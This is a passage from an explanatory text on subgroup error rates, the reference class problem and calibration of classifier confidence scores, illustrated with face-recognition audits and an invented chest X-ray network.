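Looking at gender or skin tone alone would have hidden much of the problem. Microsoft's program was wrong on 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but on 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The overall accuracy also depended on the choice of portraits. In an older US government test set, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If the program's error rate for each group had stayed the same on that set, its overall accuracy would have been about 98%.

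The table gives error rates for people whose gender the researchers already knew. Someone using the program sees only its answer, so they need to know how often that answer is right. The published rates imply that Microsoft's program labeled about 355 darker-skinned faces as male, and about 299 of them were men. The answer "male" was therefore right 84% of the time for darker-skinned faces, compared with 99% for lighter-skinned ones.

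The three companies released updates within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then tested programs from two companies that the first study had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's program had an error rate of 8.66% overall but 31.37% for darker-skinned women. Kairos's had an error rate of 6.60% overall and 22.50% for darker-skinned women.

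Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2025) still found such gaps in the program that police use to search for faces in their national database. It measured how often a search returns someone when the person in the picture is not in the database. At one of the program's lower settings, the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, which again average out to a single figure, 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 4% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The Home Office says it has since bought a new program without a statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. To turn such rates into the chance that a particular match is right, an officer would also need the base rate, meaning how often the people police search for are in the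 database.

When a network does better on one group of people than another, the cause may be something other than the trait that defines the groups. Networks that detect collapsed lungs have done better on one sex than the other, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of this gap to chest drains, which are not equally common in X-rays of men and women. When the researchers balanced the images by whether they showed a drain, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A doctor judging how likely the network was to be right about one X-ray would therefore have learned more from whether it showed a drain than from the patient's sex.

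Sometimes a model performs differently across groups because the groups have different illnesses. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* therefore compares demographic groups on the same mix of findings and labels. Wong and colleagues likewise found that the sepsis model's performance by age, sex and race varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group.

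### Finding groups that nobody recorded

A spreadsheet of patients usually has columns for age and sex but not for chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find unlabelled groups like this. One is to have experts list in advance the kinds of case that matter and label the test set accordingly. The researchers found the kinds of hip fracture on which the model did worse this way. The method takes a lot of expert time, and it cannot reveal a group the experts didn't think of.

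An expert can also look through the network's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. This is quicker, but a rare kind of case may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice a pattern.

The remaining option is to have a program search for groups. Networks turn each image into a long list of numbers before they answer, and a clustering program can sort images by how similar these numbers are. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for the images of collapsed lungs and compared a cluster where the network made many errors with one where it made few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. Someone looking at both clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, though, the same method barely separated the groups the researchers already knew about.

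*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason clustering can fail. Training pushes a network to ignore features that don't help with its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the picture. If such a feature still causes errors, the network's internal numbers may contain little trace of it, so clusters built from those numbers will miss it.

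### The cost of narrowing

Each fact added about the patient makes the group more like her but smaller. The 29% for a "yes" without a drain comes from 635 images, and its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 33%. Suppose the doctor's patient is also over 80 and had her X-ray taken in bed with a portable machine. In the invented test set, 20 of the 635 images fit that description, and the network was right on 6 of them. That is 30%, with a Wilson 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. The doctor can't tell from this whether the network is worse than usual for such patients or much better.

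To narrow the margin to about 5 points either way, she would need about 320 "yes" answers of this kind, 16 times as many as she has. To get that many with the same mix of patients, the developers would need a test set of about 160,000 images.

Even very large studies can have too few cases in a subgroup to give a precise estimate. Dutta and colleagues had nearly 200,000 visits, but only 36 cases of sepsis among patients they classed as multiracial or other. Their measure of how often alerts are right, averaged over all possible alarm levels, was 0.16 for this group, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.32. For white patients it was 0.23, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.25. The lower figure could mean that the model works poorly for the smaller group, or it could be due to chance. Choosing between groups when a patient fits several is a separate problem, but a very small group may have too little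 data to be useful.

Searching through many groups creates false alarms. Suppose the network's "yes" answers are equally reliable for every kind of patient without a drain, and an analyst calculates a 95% interval for the reliability in each of 20 separate groups of these patients. On average, one interval will miss the true figure by chance, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. The analyst may then report a weakness that doesn't exist. The clustering method has this risk because it picks out the clusters whose error rates differ most, and some pair will always differ most, even when the differences are due to chance.

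The analyst can require stronger evidence before judging any group weak. With 20 groups, a standard correction replaces the 95% intervals with 99.75% intervals, which are about 50% wider. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it also makes real weaknesses in small groups harder to detect. Alternatively, the analyst can search one half of the test set for weak groups and check them in the other half, where a group that looked bad only by chance will usually look ordinary. Each estimate then uses half as many cases.

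## Choosing the comparison group when several fit

When the invented network answers "yes" for a patient without a chest drain, it is right about 29% of the time. Suppose the doctor also knows that her patient's X-ray was taken at the bedside with a portable machine, and that the patient had a lung biopsy the day before. In a lung biopsy, a doctor takes a sample of the lung with a needle and may puncture it. In the invented test set, the portable X-ray and the biopsy each affect how often a "yes" is right.

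| "Yes" answers without a drain (invented) | Images | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 635 | 185 | 29% | 26% to 33% |
| Portable machine | 200 | 40 | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| Recent biopsy | 30 | 15 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| Both | 8 | 3 | 38% | 14% to 69% |

The patient belongs to all four groups. The doctor would conclude that the "yes" is probably a false alarm if she looks up portable machines, but equally likely to be right or wrong if she looks up biopsies. The last row describes the patient best, but it has only eight images, and its interval includes both of the other figures.

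The doctor wants an individual probability, meaning the probability of something that happens only once. She can't observe the same patient a thousand times, so she has to use the frequency in a group, which philosophers call a reference class. The difficulty of choosing this group is called the reference class problem. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces it to the logician John Venn, who wrote in 1866 that every individual thing has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes.

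### Rules for picking a group

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Buchholz (2023) explains in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* that adding a property to a class's definition makes the class narrower. If eight images are too few for reliable statistics, Reichenbach's rule excludes the last row of the table, but it doesn't determine whether to use the portable-machine group or the biopsy group. Each adds one property to the 635 images, and neither contains the other.

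In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek objects that not all classes can be ranked by narrowness, and that two classes aren't equally narrow just because each adds one property. He also finds "reliable" too vague. Thirty biopsy patients may be enough for one purpose and too few for another. Buchholz accepts that the standard depends on the context, but thinks it is clear enough for prediction, where statistics are reliable to the extent that they lead to accurate predictions. Reichenbach himself thought that someone without statistics for the overlap of two classes had to collect them.

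Without the demand for reliability, the narrowest class is always the individual alone. Buchholz discusses an American court case in which the first estimate relied on one man's data in a similar way. Charles Shonubi was caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried on all eight of his known trips. The court at first multiplied that amount by eight, but the judgment did not stand, for lack of "specific evidence". Analysts then used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. But Shonubi also belonged to the classes of all smugglers at that airport, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, and toll collectors, since that was his day job, and each class would have given a different estimate.

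Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, proposed dividing a class by every property known to change the probability of the outcome, and by no others. He called the resulting classes homogeneous. Leaving out irrelevant properties keeps more cases in each class, but the portable machine and the biopsy are both relevant, so a doctor who follows this rule is back to using the eight images.

A statistical model can use the larger groups to estimate the probability for a patient who belongs to several of them. The odds that a "yes" without a drain is right are 185 to 450, or 0.41. With a portable machine they are 0.25, which is 0.61 times as high, and after a biopsy they are 1, which is 2.43 times as high. If biopsies and portable machines are unrelated among the right answers, and also among the wrong ones, the two factors multiply. The odds for a patient with both are then 0.41 × 0.61 × 2.43 ≈ 0.61,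 a probability of about 38%. This agrees with the last row of the table, though eight images are a weak check. The assumption would fail if, say, doctors used a portable machine after a biopsy only when the patient was struggling to breathe.

Hájek thinks the question of which figure is the patient's true probability disappears once people accept that every probability is conditional on something. A probability of 20% given a portable machine does not contradict one of 50% given a biopsy. He concedes that this doesn't settle which figure the doctor should use.

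### Good models that disagree about the same patient

Doctors often leave the choice of group to a risk calculator, a formula that combines several facts about a patient. But different calculators combine different facts. Stern describes a comparison by Lemeshow and colleagues (1995) of two calculators that estimate the probability that an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. One used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common. Tested on 11,320 patients, the two were about equally good at separating patients who died from those who survived, and their probabilities matched the death rates about equally well. Their average estimates differed by only one percentage point. But for 19.1% of patients the two estimates differed by 10 to 20 points, and for another 19.8% they differed by more than 20.

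Stern shows why this can happen with an example of six patients, three of whom will have a heart attack. A reasonable method might sort them into a high-risk group, in which two of three have the attack, and a low-risk group, in which one of three does. There are nine ways to do this, since the high-risk group can contain any two of the three patients who will have an attack and any one of the three who won't. All nine methods are equally accurate by the usual measures, but each patient is in the high-risk group under some of them and in the low-risk group under others.

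The intensive-care comparison shows that validating a calculator on thousands of patients doesn't make its figure the only reasonable one for the next patient. It doesn't prove Stern's stronger conclusion, that patients have no single true risk for a calculator to find. Two calculators that use different facts should sometimes give different figures, and one that used all the facts might do better than either.

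Models can also differ in their predictions even if they have the same training data, inputs and average error, as Höltgen (2026) notes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Marx and colleagues studied it in 2020, and the statistician Leo Breiman had called it the "Rashomon effect" in 2001, according to Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*.

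Suppose a second network also scores 94% on the 10,000 X-rays. Each network makes 600 mistakes. Whenever their answers differ, exactly one is right, so they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 1,200 images. If they disagree on 400, both are right on 9,200 and both are wrong on 400. When they agree, their shared answer is right in 9,200 of 9,600 cases, about 96%. When they disagree, each is right exactly half the time, because their accuracies are equal. So if a doctor gets conflicting answers for an image, 94% is far too high a probability for either answer. The 50% is also an average. If one network outputs "yes" and the other "no", the "no" may be right more often, since most lungs in the test set are healthy.

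### Whether a deep network can choose the group

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks, which have many layers, overcome some instances of the reference class problem. He treats choosing a class as choosing the variables in a statistical model. Each variable describes a property, such as age or the brightness of one pixel, so a model with more variables uses a narrower class.

Traditional methods involve a trade-off between a narrow comparison group and reliable statistics. A model with very many variables can fit accidents of its training data and then predict badly, but dropping variables to prevent this may remove relevant ones. Many deep networks, however, use thousands of variables, fit their training examples perfectly and still predict new cases well. According to Buchholz, such networks can have both a narrow comparison group and reliable statistics.

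Buchholz then argues that their classes are also homogeneous. Training keeps adjusting the network as long as this reduces its errors on the training examples. If the network did not yet use a relevant variable, using it would reduce the errors further, so a fully trained network must use all the relevant ones. The usual training method also tends to find simple solutions, in which many of the network's internal weights are small or zero. Buchholz argues that this removes the irrelevant variables.

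Buchholz limits the argument to prediction and explicitly sets aside the version of the problem in which someone wants a probability for a single case. He also says that the argument fails if training gets stuck before reaching the lowest possible error, or if tiny changes to the input can fool the network.

Even within those limits, it is doubtful that low training error implies homogeneity. Different sets of variables may fit the training examples perfectly, and two equally accurate networks that disagree about a patient have in effect put her in different classes. Training also rewards a network for using the chest drain, because it is highly relevant to the prediction across the whole training set, even though it doesn't help with an undiagnosed patient.

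Accurate prediction from many variables also doesn't tell the doctor how likely a particular "yes" is to be right. The invented network uses every pixel of the X-ray, but she still has to count its successes in some group of cases, and the table gives 20% for one group and 50% for another. The X-ray doesn't show that the patient had a biopsy. Buchholz acknowledges in a footnote that the network's comparison group is the narrowest possible only relative to the data it has.

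### From groups to individuals, and the reverse

Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, distinguishes two ways of connecting individual risks with group frequencies. The "group to individual" approach starts with the frequencies. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, an insurer picks a few facts about him, such as his age and whether he smokes, and uses the death rate among people who share them. The X-ray table works the same way and has the same weakness, which is that the estimate depends on which facts someone picked.

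Dawid sees no good reason to expect the rate to settle at what he calls a "deep" risk as the insurer adds more facts. This would be hard to check, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Even the probability of heads in a coin toss might become 0 or 1 if someone knew enough about the thumb, the coin and the air. Similarly, the patient's lung either has collapsed or hasn't, and a CT scan would show which.

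A forecaster using the "individual to group" approach first assigns each case a probability, by any method, and then compares these probabilities with what happens in groups of cases. Roth and colleagues note that most machine learning works this way. How much the comparison reveals depends on the groups. If it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered ones, a forecaster who always says 50% is right about all days taken together but badly wrong about the odd-numbered days.

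Dawid's strictest test requires forecasts to match the frequency in every group that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. He proved that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass, their probabilities must become almost identical in the long run. This comes close to fixing individual probabilities without choosing a reference class, but the result applies to endless sequences of cases. A forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of patients and still pass, so the test does not fix the probability for any one patient.

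The probability also depends on what information the forecaster has. One forecaster might see only the X-rays while another also knows the biopsy results. Each could pass the test for the information they have and still give this patient a different probability. Dawid thinks people with more detailed information should normally use it. He adds that detailed forecasts are harder to get right, so it can make sense to deliberately use only a few characteristics. He says in a footnote that "there are no such things" as objective individual risks.

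Data about outcomes cannot reveal the true probabilities of individual events, whether or not such probabilities exist. Roth and colleagues compare a world where the probability of rain is 1/2 every day with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. We could not distinguish these worlds by their weather records, just as we could not distinguish the two populations of X-rays with 94% accuracy by counting correct answers. But if a forecaster predicted new days more accurately than the constant 1/2 did, someone who believed in that constant would have to admit it was wrong. Data can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not that either has found the true probabilities.

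### Making two models agree

Roth and colleagues use such comparisons to bring two disagreeing models together. They measure a model's error with the Brier score, the average of

( f(x) − y )²,

where f(x) is the probability the model gives for case x, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose models A and B each estimate the probability of a collapsed lung for 10,000 new patients. For 2,000 of them, A estimates 40% and B estimates 20%, and for the rest the two agree. At most one model can be right on average about the 2,000, and the outcomes show which is further off. If 500 of the 2,000 (25%) have a collapsed lung, A is 15 points too high and B is 5 points too low. The procedure lowers A's estimates for these patients by 15 points. This reduces A's Brier score by the group's share of all patients times the square of the correction, 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045. The models now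 differ by only 5 points. If the users chose to count only gaps above 10 points as disagreements, the procedure stops here.

In general, let ε be the smallest gap that counts, and suppose the models disagree by more than that on a share α of cases. The procedure separates the cases where A is higher from those where B is higher. At least one of these groups contains a share α/2 or more. The models' average estimates in that group differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be ε/2 or more away from the real frequency. Correcting it lowers its Brier score by at least

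(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The procedure then looks for remaining disagreements and repeats. Because a Brier score cannot fall below zero, the procedure must stop after a limited number of corrections, and it stops only when the models disagree on less than a share α of cases. So two models that disagree widely cannot both be as good as possible, even if they are equally accurate. The corrected models may be of a different type from the originals, and Roth and colleagues think predictive multiplicity persists in practice because developers usually search within one type of model.

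The procedure guarantees that the models' predictions agree, but those predictions may be false. In the example, A and B end up predicting 25% and 20% for all 2,000 patients. Suppose the 500 with a collapsed lung were exactly those who had had a biopsy, a fact that neither model uses. The procedure would still have stopped, even though anyone who knew about the biopsies could have predicted every case correctly.

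It can also need a lot of data, which must be new to both models. Roth and colleagues call the amount "remarkably small" because it doesn't grow with the models' complexity. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed is 1/(α³ε²). That is about 100,000 for the models to agree within 10 points on 90% of cases, and about 10 billion for them to agree within one point on 99%. These amounts guarantee success, so fewer cases may be enough, but no hospital could supply 10 billion.

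Suppose two models agree within one point for 99% of people, and Kasey is in the other 1%. The philosopher Konstantin Genin asks why Kasey should care that the models agree about almost everyone else. Roth and colleagues reply that they can say nothing about Kasey's true individual probability, but they can promise that few people are in his position. Because such cases are rare, an institution can send them to a panel of experts or use whichever estimate is better for the person.

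That is a good policy for an institution, but it doesn't give Kasey a probability. Even for people in the 99%, two models can agree because they make the same mistake. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, therefore separate predicting for many people from finding one person's probability. They think statistical tools can greatly reduce the first problem but say these tools cannot solve the second.

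### A good record as a reason to believe

Some philosophers would say that the doctor doesn't need an individual probability. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman define the most common form of reliabilism as the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. People trust thermometers on this basis without knowing how they work or calculating the probability that today's reading is right. A neural network with a long record of correct answers might deserve the same trust.

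Durán develops this view for machine learning in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*. He thinks users can be justified in believing a network's output without understanding its inner workings, if there are enough signs that the network is reliable. He groups these signs into the system's technical soundness, its place in scientific practice, and its acceptance after debate in the relevant communities.

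Durán argues that accuracy alone isn't enough to justify believing a network's prediction. His example is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, including 730 of people who were wanted or convicted, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their facial features, however accurately the network sorts the photos.

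Reliabilists are right that a track record is evidence. The invented network's "no" was correct in 98% of cases, and a doctor with no reason to think her patient unusual can sensibly rely on it. But a justified belief can still be false, and we can't work out how often this kind of answer is wrong just from knowing that the process is called reliable.

The main objection is what Conee and Feldman call the generality problem. Every belief comes from many kinds of process at once. In PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism*, someone's belief that they are looking at a computer comes from vision, from vision in good conditions, and from vision in good conditions at that exact place and time. The "yes" for this patient also comes from several processes: reading chest X-rays (94% right), answering "yes" on chest X-rays (65%), and answering "yes" on bedside X-rays without a drain (20%).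 Whether the process is reliable depends on which description one uses, so the doctor must still choose a reference class.

*Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, by Dutant and Olsson, examines James Beebe's statistical method for picking the right description. Any rule that keeps adding relevant facts risks ending with a single case, where the process is either 100% or 0% reliable. Grote and colleagues describe Stefan Buijsman's suggestion that a process need only be reliable in circumstances similar to the actual one, as long as the range of circumstances is wide enough that a correct output isn't an accident. This seems closer to what a doctor needs, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar. Grote and colleagues also worry that Durán's approach assumes too much. It relies on experts and established standards to identify trustworthy systems, but in medicine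 and criminal justice people still disagree about how far to trust such systems.

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) argues that statistics alone can never establish that a model is reliable. A success rate on test data supports a prediction about new cases only if they resemble the old ones, and old data cannot prove that they will. A network may also have learned a feature that only coincidentally matched the right labels. Scorzato accepts that ordinary science also relies on unproven assumptions, but he thinks deep networks are worse off because their assumptions are so numerous and hard to state, whereas a traditional scientific model usually specifies, in measurable terms, where it applies. The success rate is still worth using, but his argument is a reason to spell out the assumptions behind it. The doctor who uses the 20% assumes that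 her hospital's bedside X-rays resemble those in the test set, which she can at least partly check.

### Choosing by purpose

Höltgen says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In his view, every probability is the output of a method that turns a simplified description of a situation into a number, and there is no true probability for that number to match. Dawid had asked whether the actress Angelina Jolie was right to take the 87% risk of breast cancer her doctors gave her as her own risk. Höltgen says she was, provided everyone understands that the figure depends on the method.

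One way to judge a method is to check whether its probabilities add up to the number of events in the groups that matter to the user. A radiology department planning CT scans for all 200 bedside patients with a "yes" from the network should use 20% and expect about 40 collapsed lungs. A ward caring for biopsy patients should use 50%.

But the patient belongs to both groups, and matching both totals doesn't determine her probability. A method could give 20% to the eight patients with both features, 20% to the other bedside patients and 61% to the other biopsy patients. These probabilities add up to the correct totals of 40 collapsed lungs among bedside patients and 15 among biopsy patients. Another method could match the same totals by giving the eight patients 50%, the other bedside patients 19% and the other biopsy patients 50%. Höltgen, much like Hájek, removes the question of which probability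 is the true one, but the doctor still has to choose a method.

He recognizes that single decisions are harder. His main argument is that good probabilities lead to good results over many decisions with similar stakes, but someone choosing a cancer treatment may face only one. A method's past success may then give only a weak reason to rely on it, so he suggests being more cautious than usual. If the doctor is cautious, the choice of group may not matter. If a 20% chance of a collapsed lung is enough to justify a CT scan, she should order one whether the right figure is 20%, 38% or 50%.

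## Testing and correcting the network's own confidence score

Most classifiers attach a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, to each answer. Unlike validation accuracy, the score varies from one X-ray to the next, so the doctor might hope to use it without choosing a comparison group. For the doctor's patient, the invented network might output "yes" with a score of 0.97. Answers with that score may be right much less than 97% of the time, so the doctor can't assume there is a 97% probability that the lung has collapsed. Developers can check how often such answers are right by comparing scores with labels, and they can often correct the scores without retraining the network.

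### Where the score comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each possible answer, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, and the network's answer is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into confidence scores:

score for answer k = exp(z_k) / [ exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) ].

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. For three answers with logits 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The scores are then about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

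A network's scores can add up to 1, as the probabilities of competing answers must, without being probabilities of anything. Softmax would turn even the logits of an untrained network with random settings into numbers that add up to 1. If someone gave the X-ray network a photograph of a dog, its scores for "yes" and "no" would still add up to 1, because the network has no third answer.

Accuracy doesn't determine how large the logits should be. Doubling every logit doesn't change which one is largest, so every answer stays the same, but the top score in the example rises from 0.94 to 0.997. Two networks could therefore give identical answers, both with 94% validation accuracy, while one has scores around 0.6 and the other around 0.999.

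### Comparing scores with results

A network is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P( output = label | score = p ) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a network's scores are calibrated, about 80 of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, for instance, should be right. This definition covers only the answer the network gives. A stricter one also requires the scores of all the other classes to match their frequencies.

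The definition of calibration uses a reference class, which is all the cases that get the same score. A calibrated score of 0.8 therefore means that 80% of the predictions with that score are correct. Like the figures in the earlier tables, this is a frequency within a group, but here the cases are grouped by the network's score.

To check calibration, developers sort held-out examples into bins by confidence score and plot each bin's accuracy against its mean score. In this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the network is overconfident, with scores higher than its accuracy, and points above it mean the network is underconfident. The usual diagram doesn't show how many examples each bin contains.

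The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. For N examples, of which n_b are in bin b,

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × | share right in b − mean score in b |.

Suppose we put the invented network's "yes" answers in one bin, with a mean score of 0.97, and its "no" answers in another, with a mean score of 0.99.

| Invented example | Answers | Mean score | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
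|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1,300 | 97% | 65.4% | 31.6 points | 4.1 points |
| "No" | 8,700 | 99% | 98.3% | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| ECE | | | | | 4.7 points |

The doctor acts mainly on "yes" answers, and their scores are 32 points too high. The network's ECE of 4.7% would still not look alarming, because most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE of 4% to 10% before any correction. The ECE is this low because, like validation accuracy, it weights each kind of case by its share of the test set, and most of this test set consists of easy "no" answers.

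Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 32 points, and that is the gap that matters. In a test with many bins, though, the largest gap may be due to chance in a bin with few examples. It is safer to report the calibration of "yes" and "no" answers separately, with the number of each.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless if it is the same for every prediction, like the forecaster's constant 30% chance of rain. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out that ECE does not measure whether answers with higher scores are right more often. That property, called resolution, needs its own test.

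### How training can spoil the score

Developers usually train classifiers to minimize log loss, the average of −log(q), where q is the score the network gives to the correct label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing it would produce calibrated scores, because log loss is lowest when the scores equal the true frequencies of the labels.

A large network trained on limited data may learn to classify nearly all its training examples correctly. Further training can then barely improve its accuracy on them, but it can still lower the log loss. Raising the score of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Scaling up all the logits is enough to do this, so training keeps pushing the scores toward 1.

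New examples are a different matter, because the network still gets some of them wrong. Take a network that is right on 94% of new images. If all its scores are 0.94, its log loss on a two-class task is

−0.94 × log(0.94) − 0.06 × log(0.06) ≈ 0.23.

If all its scores are 0.999, the loss is about 0.42. Its answers are equally accurate, but each wrong one now costs far more.

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the log loss on test images got worse while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. They wrote that the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

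Guo and colleagues' results surprised people because a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. They compared networks that differed in one respect at a time and found that expected calibration error grew as they added layers or made the layers wider, even where this reduced the error rate. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large internal weights, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown the cause, but these results fit the explanation from log loss, since larger networks with weaker penalties can more easily push their training scores toward 1.

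The mix of training examples can also distort scores. Developers often train a network on extra examples of a rare condition so that it learns to recognize the condition. Suppose half the training images showed a collapsed lung, and the network's scores were correct for that mix. A "yes" from the invented network multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by 17, so at even starting odds its score would be 17/18, or 94%. In the test set, where only 10% have a collapsed lung, a "yes" is right 65% of the time. The scores for "no" answers would be too low, at about 86%, although 98% of those answers are right.

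*Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for the underconfidence of three networks that classify cervical cells. Their developers had used weighted sampling to even out the classes in training.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides all the logits by one positive number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top score falls from 0.94 to 0.74. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same.

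Developers find T as follows:

1. Finish training and leave the network's internal weights alone from then on.
2. Run the network on labeled examples that it was not trained on, and save the logits.
3. For different values of T, divide the logits by T, apply softmax and calculate the average log loss.
4. Keep the T with the lowest loss and use it for every new case.
5. Measure calibration on a further set of labeled examples, since T already fits the ones in step 2.

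Finding T takes a fraction of a second. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images to find T and 10,000 to test the result. The correction reduced a 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing its accuracy. One number was enough to do this for a network with 100 classes, which suggests that the main fault was that the logits were too large overall, as one would expect if training had kept inflating them.

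The invented network is a harder case. Suppose all its "yes" answers have a score of 0.97 and all its "no" answers have a score of 0.99. The temperature with the lowest log loss is then about 1.5, which lowers the "yes" scores to 0.91 and the "no" scores to 0.95. Only 65% of the "yes" answers are right, so their scores are still 25 points too high. The "no" scores, which were nearly correct, are now 3 points too low. This raises ECE from 4.7% to 5.8%.

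The network is biased toward "yes". A temperature can't correct this, because it can't lower the network's confidence in one kind of answer without also lowering it in the other.

### Other ways to correct the score

Platt scaling adds a shift. For a two-class task, let z be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The corrected probability of "yes" is then

1 / ( 1 + exp(−(az + b)) ),

and developers choose a and b to minimize the log loss on held-out examples. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. In the invented example, a = 0.58 and b = −1.38 give "yes" answers a score of 65% and "no" answers a score of 98%, which is exactly right. The fit is exact only because there are two numbers to choose and two groups to match. The shift also has a side effect. If the network had given some X-ray a "yes" with a score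 below about 0.92, the corrected probability of a collapsed lung would be under 50%, and the answer would become "no".

In histogram binning, developers sort the held-out examples into bins by score and replace each score with the share of correct predictions in its bin, instead of using a formula. With one bin for "yes" and another for "no", this gives the predictive values from the original table, 65% and 98%. Using more bins separates low-confidence "yes" predictions from high-confidence ones, but leaves fewer examples in each bin.

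Isotonic regression chooses its bins from the data. It sorts the examples by score, then merges neighboring groups wherever the group with the higher score has the lower frequency of "yes" labels. Each final group's frequency becomes its corrected probability, which therefore never falls as the score rises. If none of the held-out patients in the lowest group has a collapsed lung, the corrected probability there is zero, a certainty that no finite sample can justify.

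| Method | What it fits | What it assumes | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | All logits are too large or too small by the same factor | Fewest, roughly as many as for a single bin |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers for a two-class task | A stretch and a shift of the logits correct the error | Somewhat more, with enough examples of both classes |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase | Higher scores never mean lower frequencies | Many, since the steps can follow chance patterns |
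| Histogram binning | One frequency per bin | Cases in the same bin can share one probability | About 350 per bin for a margin of 5 points at 65% |

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a trade-off between Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling suits S-shaped distortions. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in the right order, but it more easily fits noise in the sample.

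The trade-off is worse for tasks with many classes. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling, lets every logit affect every corrected score. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 5,000 images. It raised the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 25.5%. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) makes the method usable by starting from temperature scaling and penalizing every departure from it, more heavily when labels are scarce.

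*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of correction methods so far, covers nearly 2,000 combinations of data and model. It found that smooth formulas worked better than binning, which often made predictions worse. On average, Platt scaling and two closely related methods did best on two-class tasks, and the penalized form of matrix scaling did best on tasks with more classes. The benefit of correction depended on the model. Image networks clearly benefited, but no method consistently improved the scores of older kinds of model on two-class tasks with spreadsheet data.

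All these methods treat the held-out labels as correct. If 3% of the labels are wrong at random, answers that are right 99.9% of the time will match only about 97% of the labels, and a correction fitted to those labels will lower the answers' scores to about 97%. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, found that wrong labels harm this correction more than they harm training. He proposes a version of temperature scaling that allows for an estimated rate of wrong labels. An audit like the one described earlier could supply that estimate.

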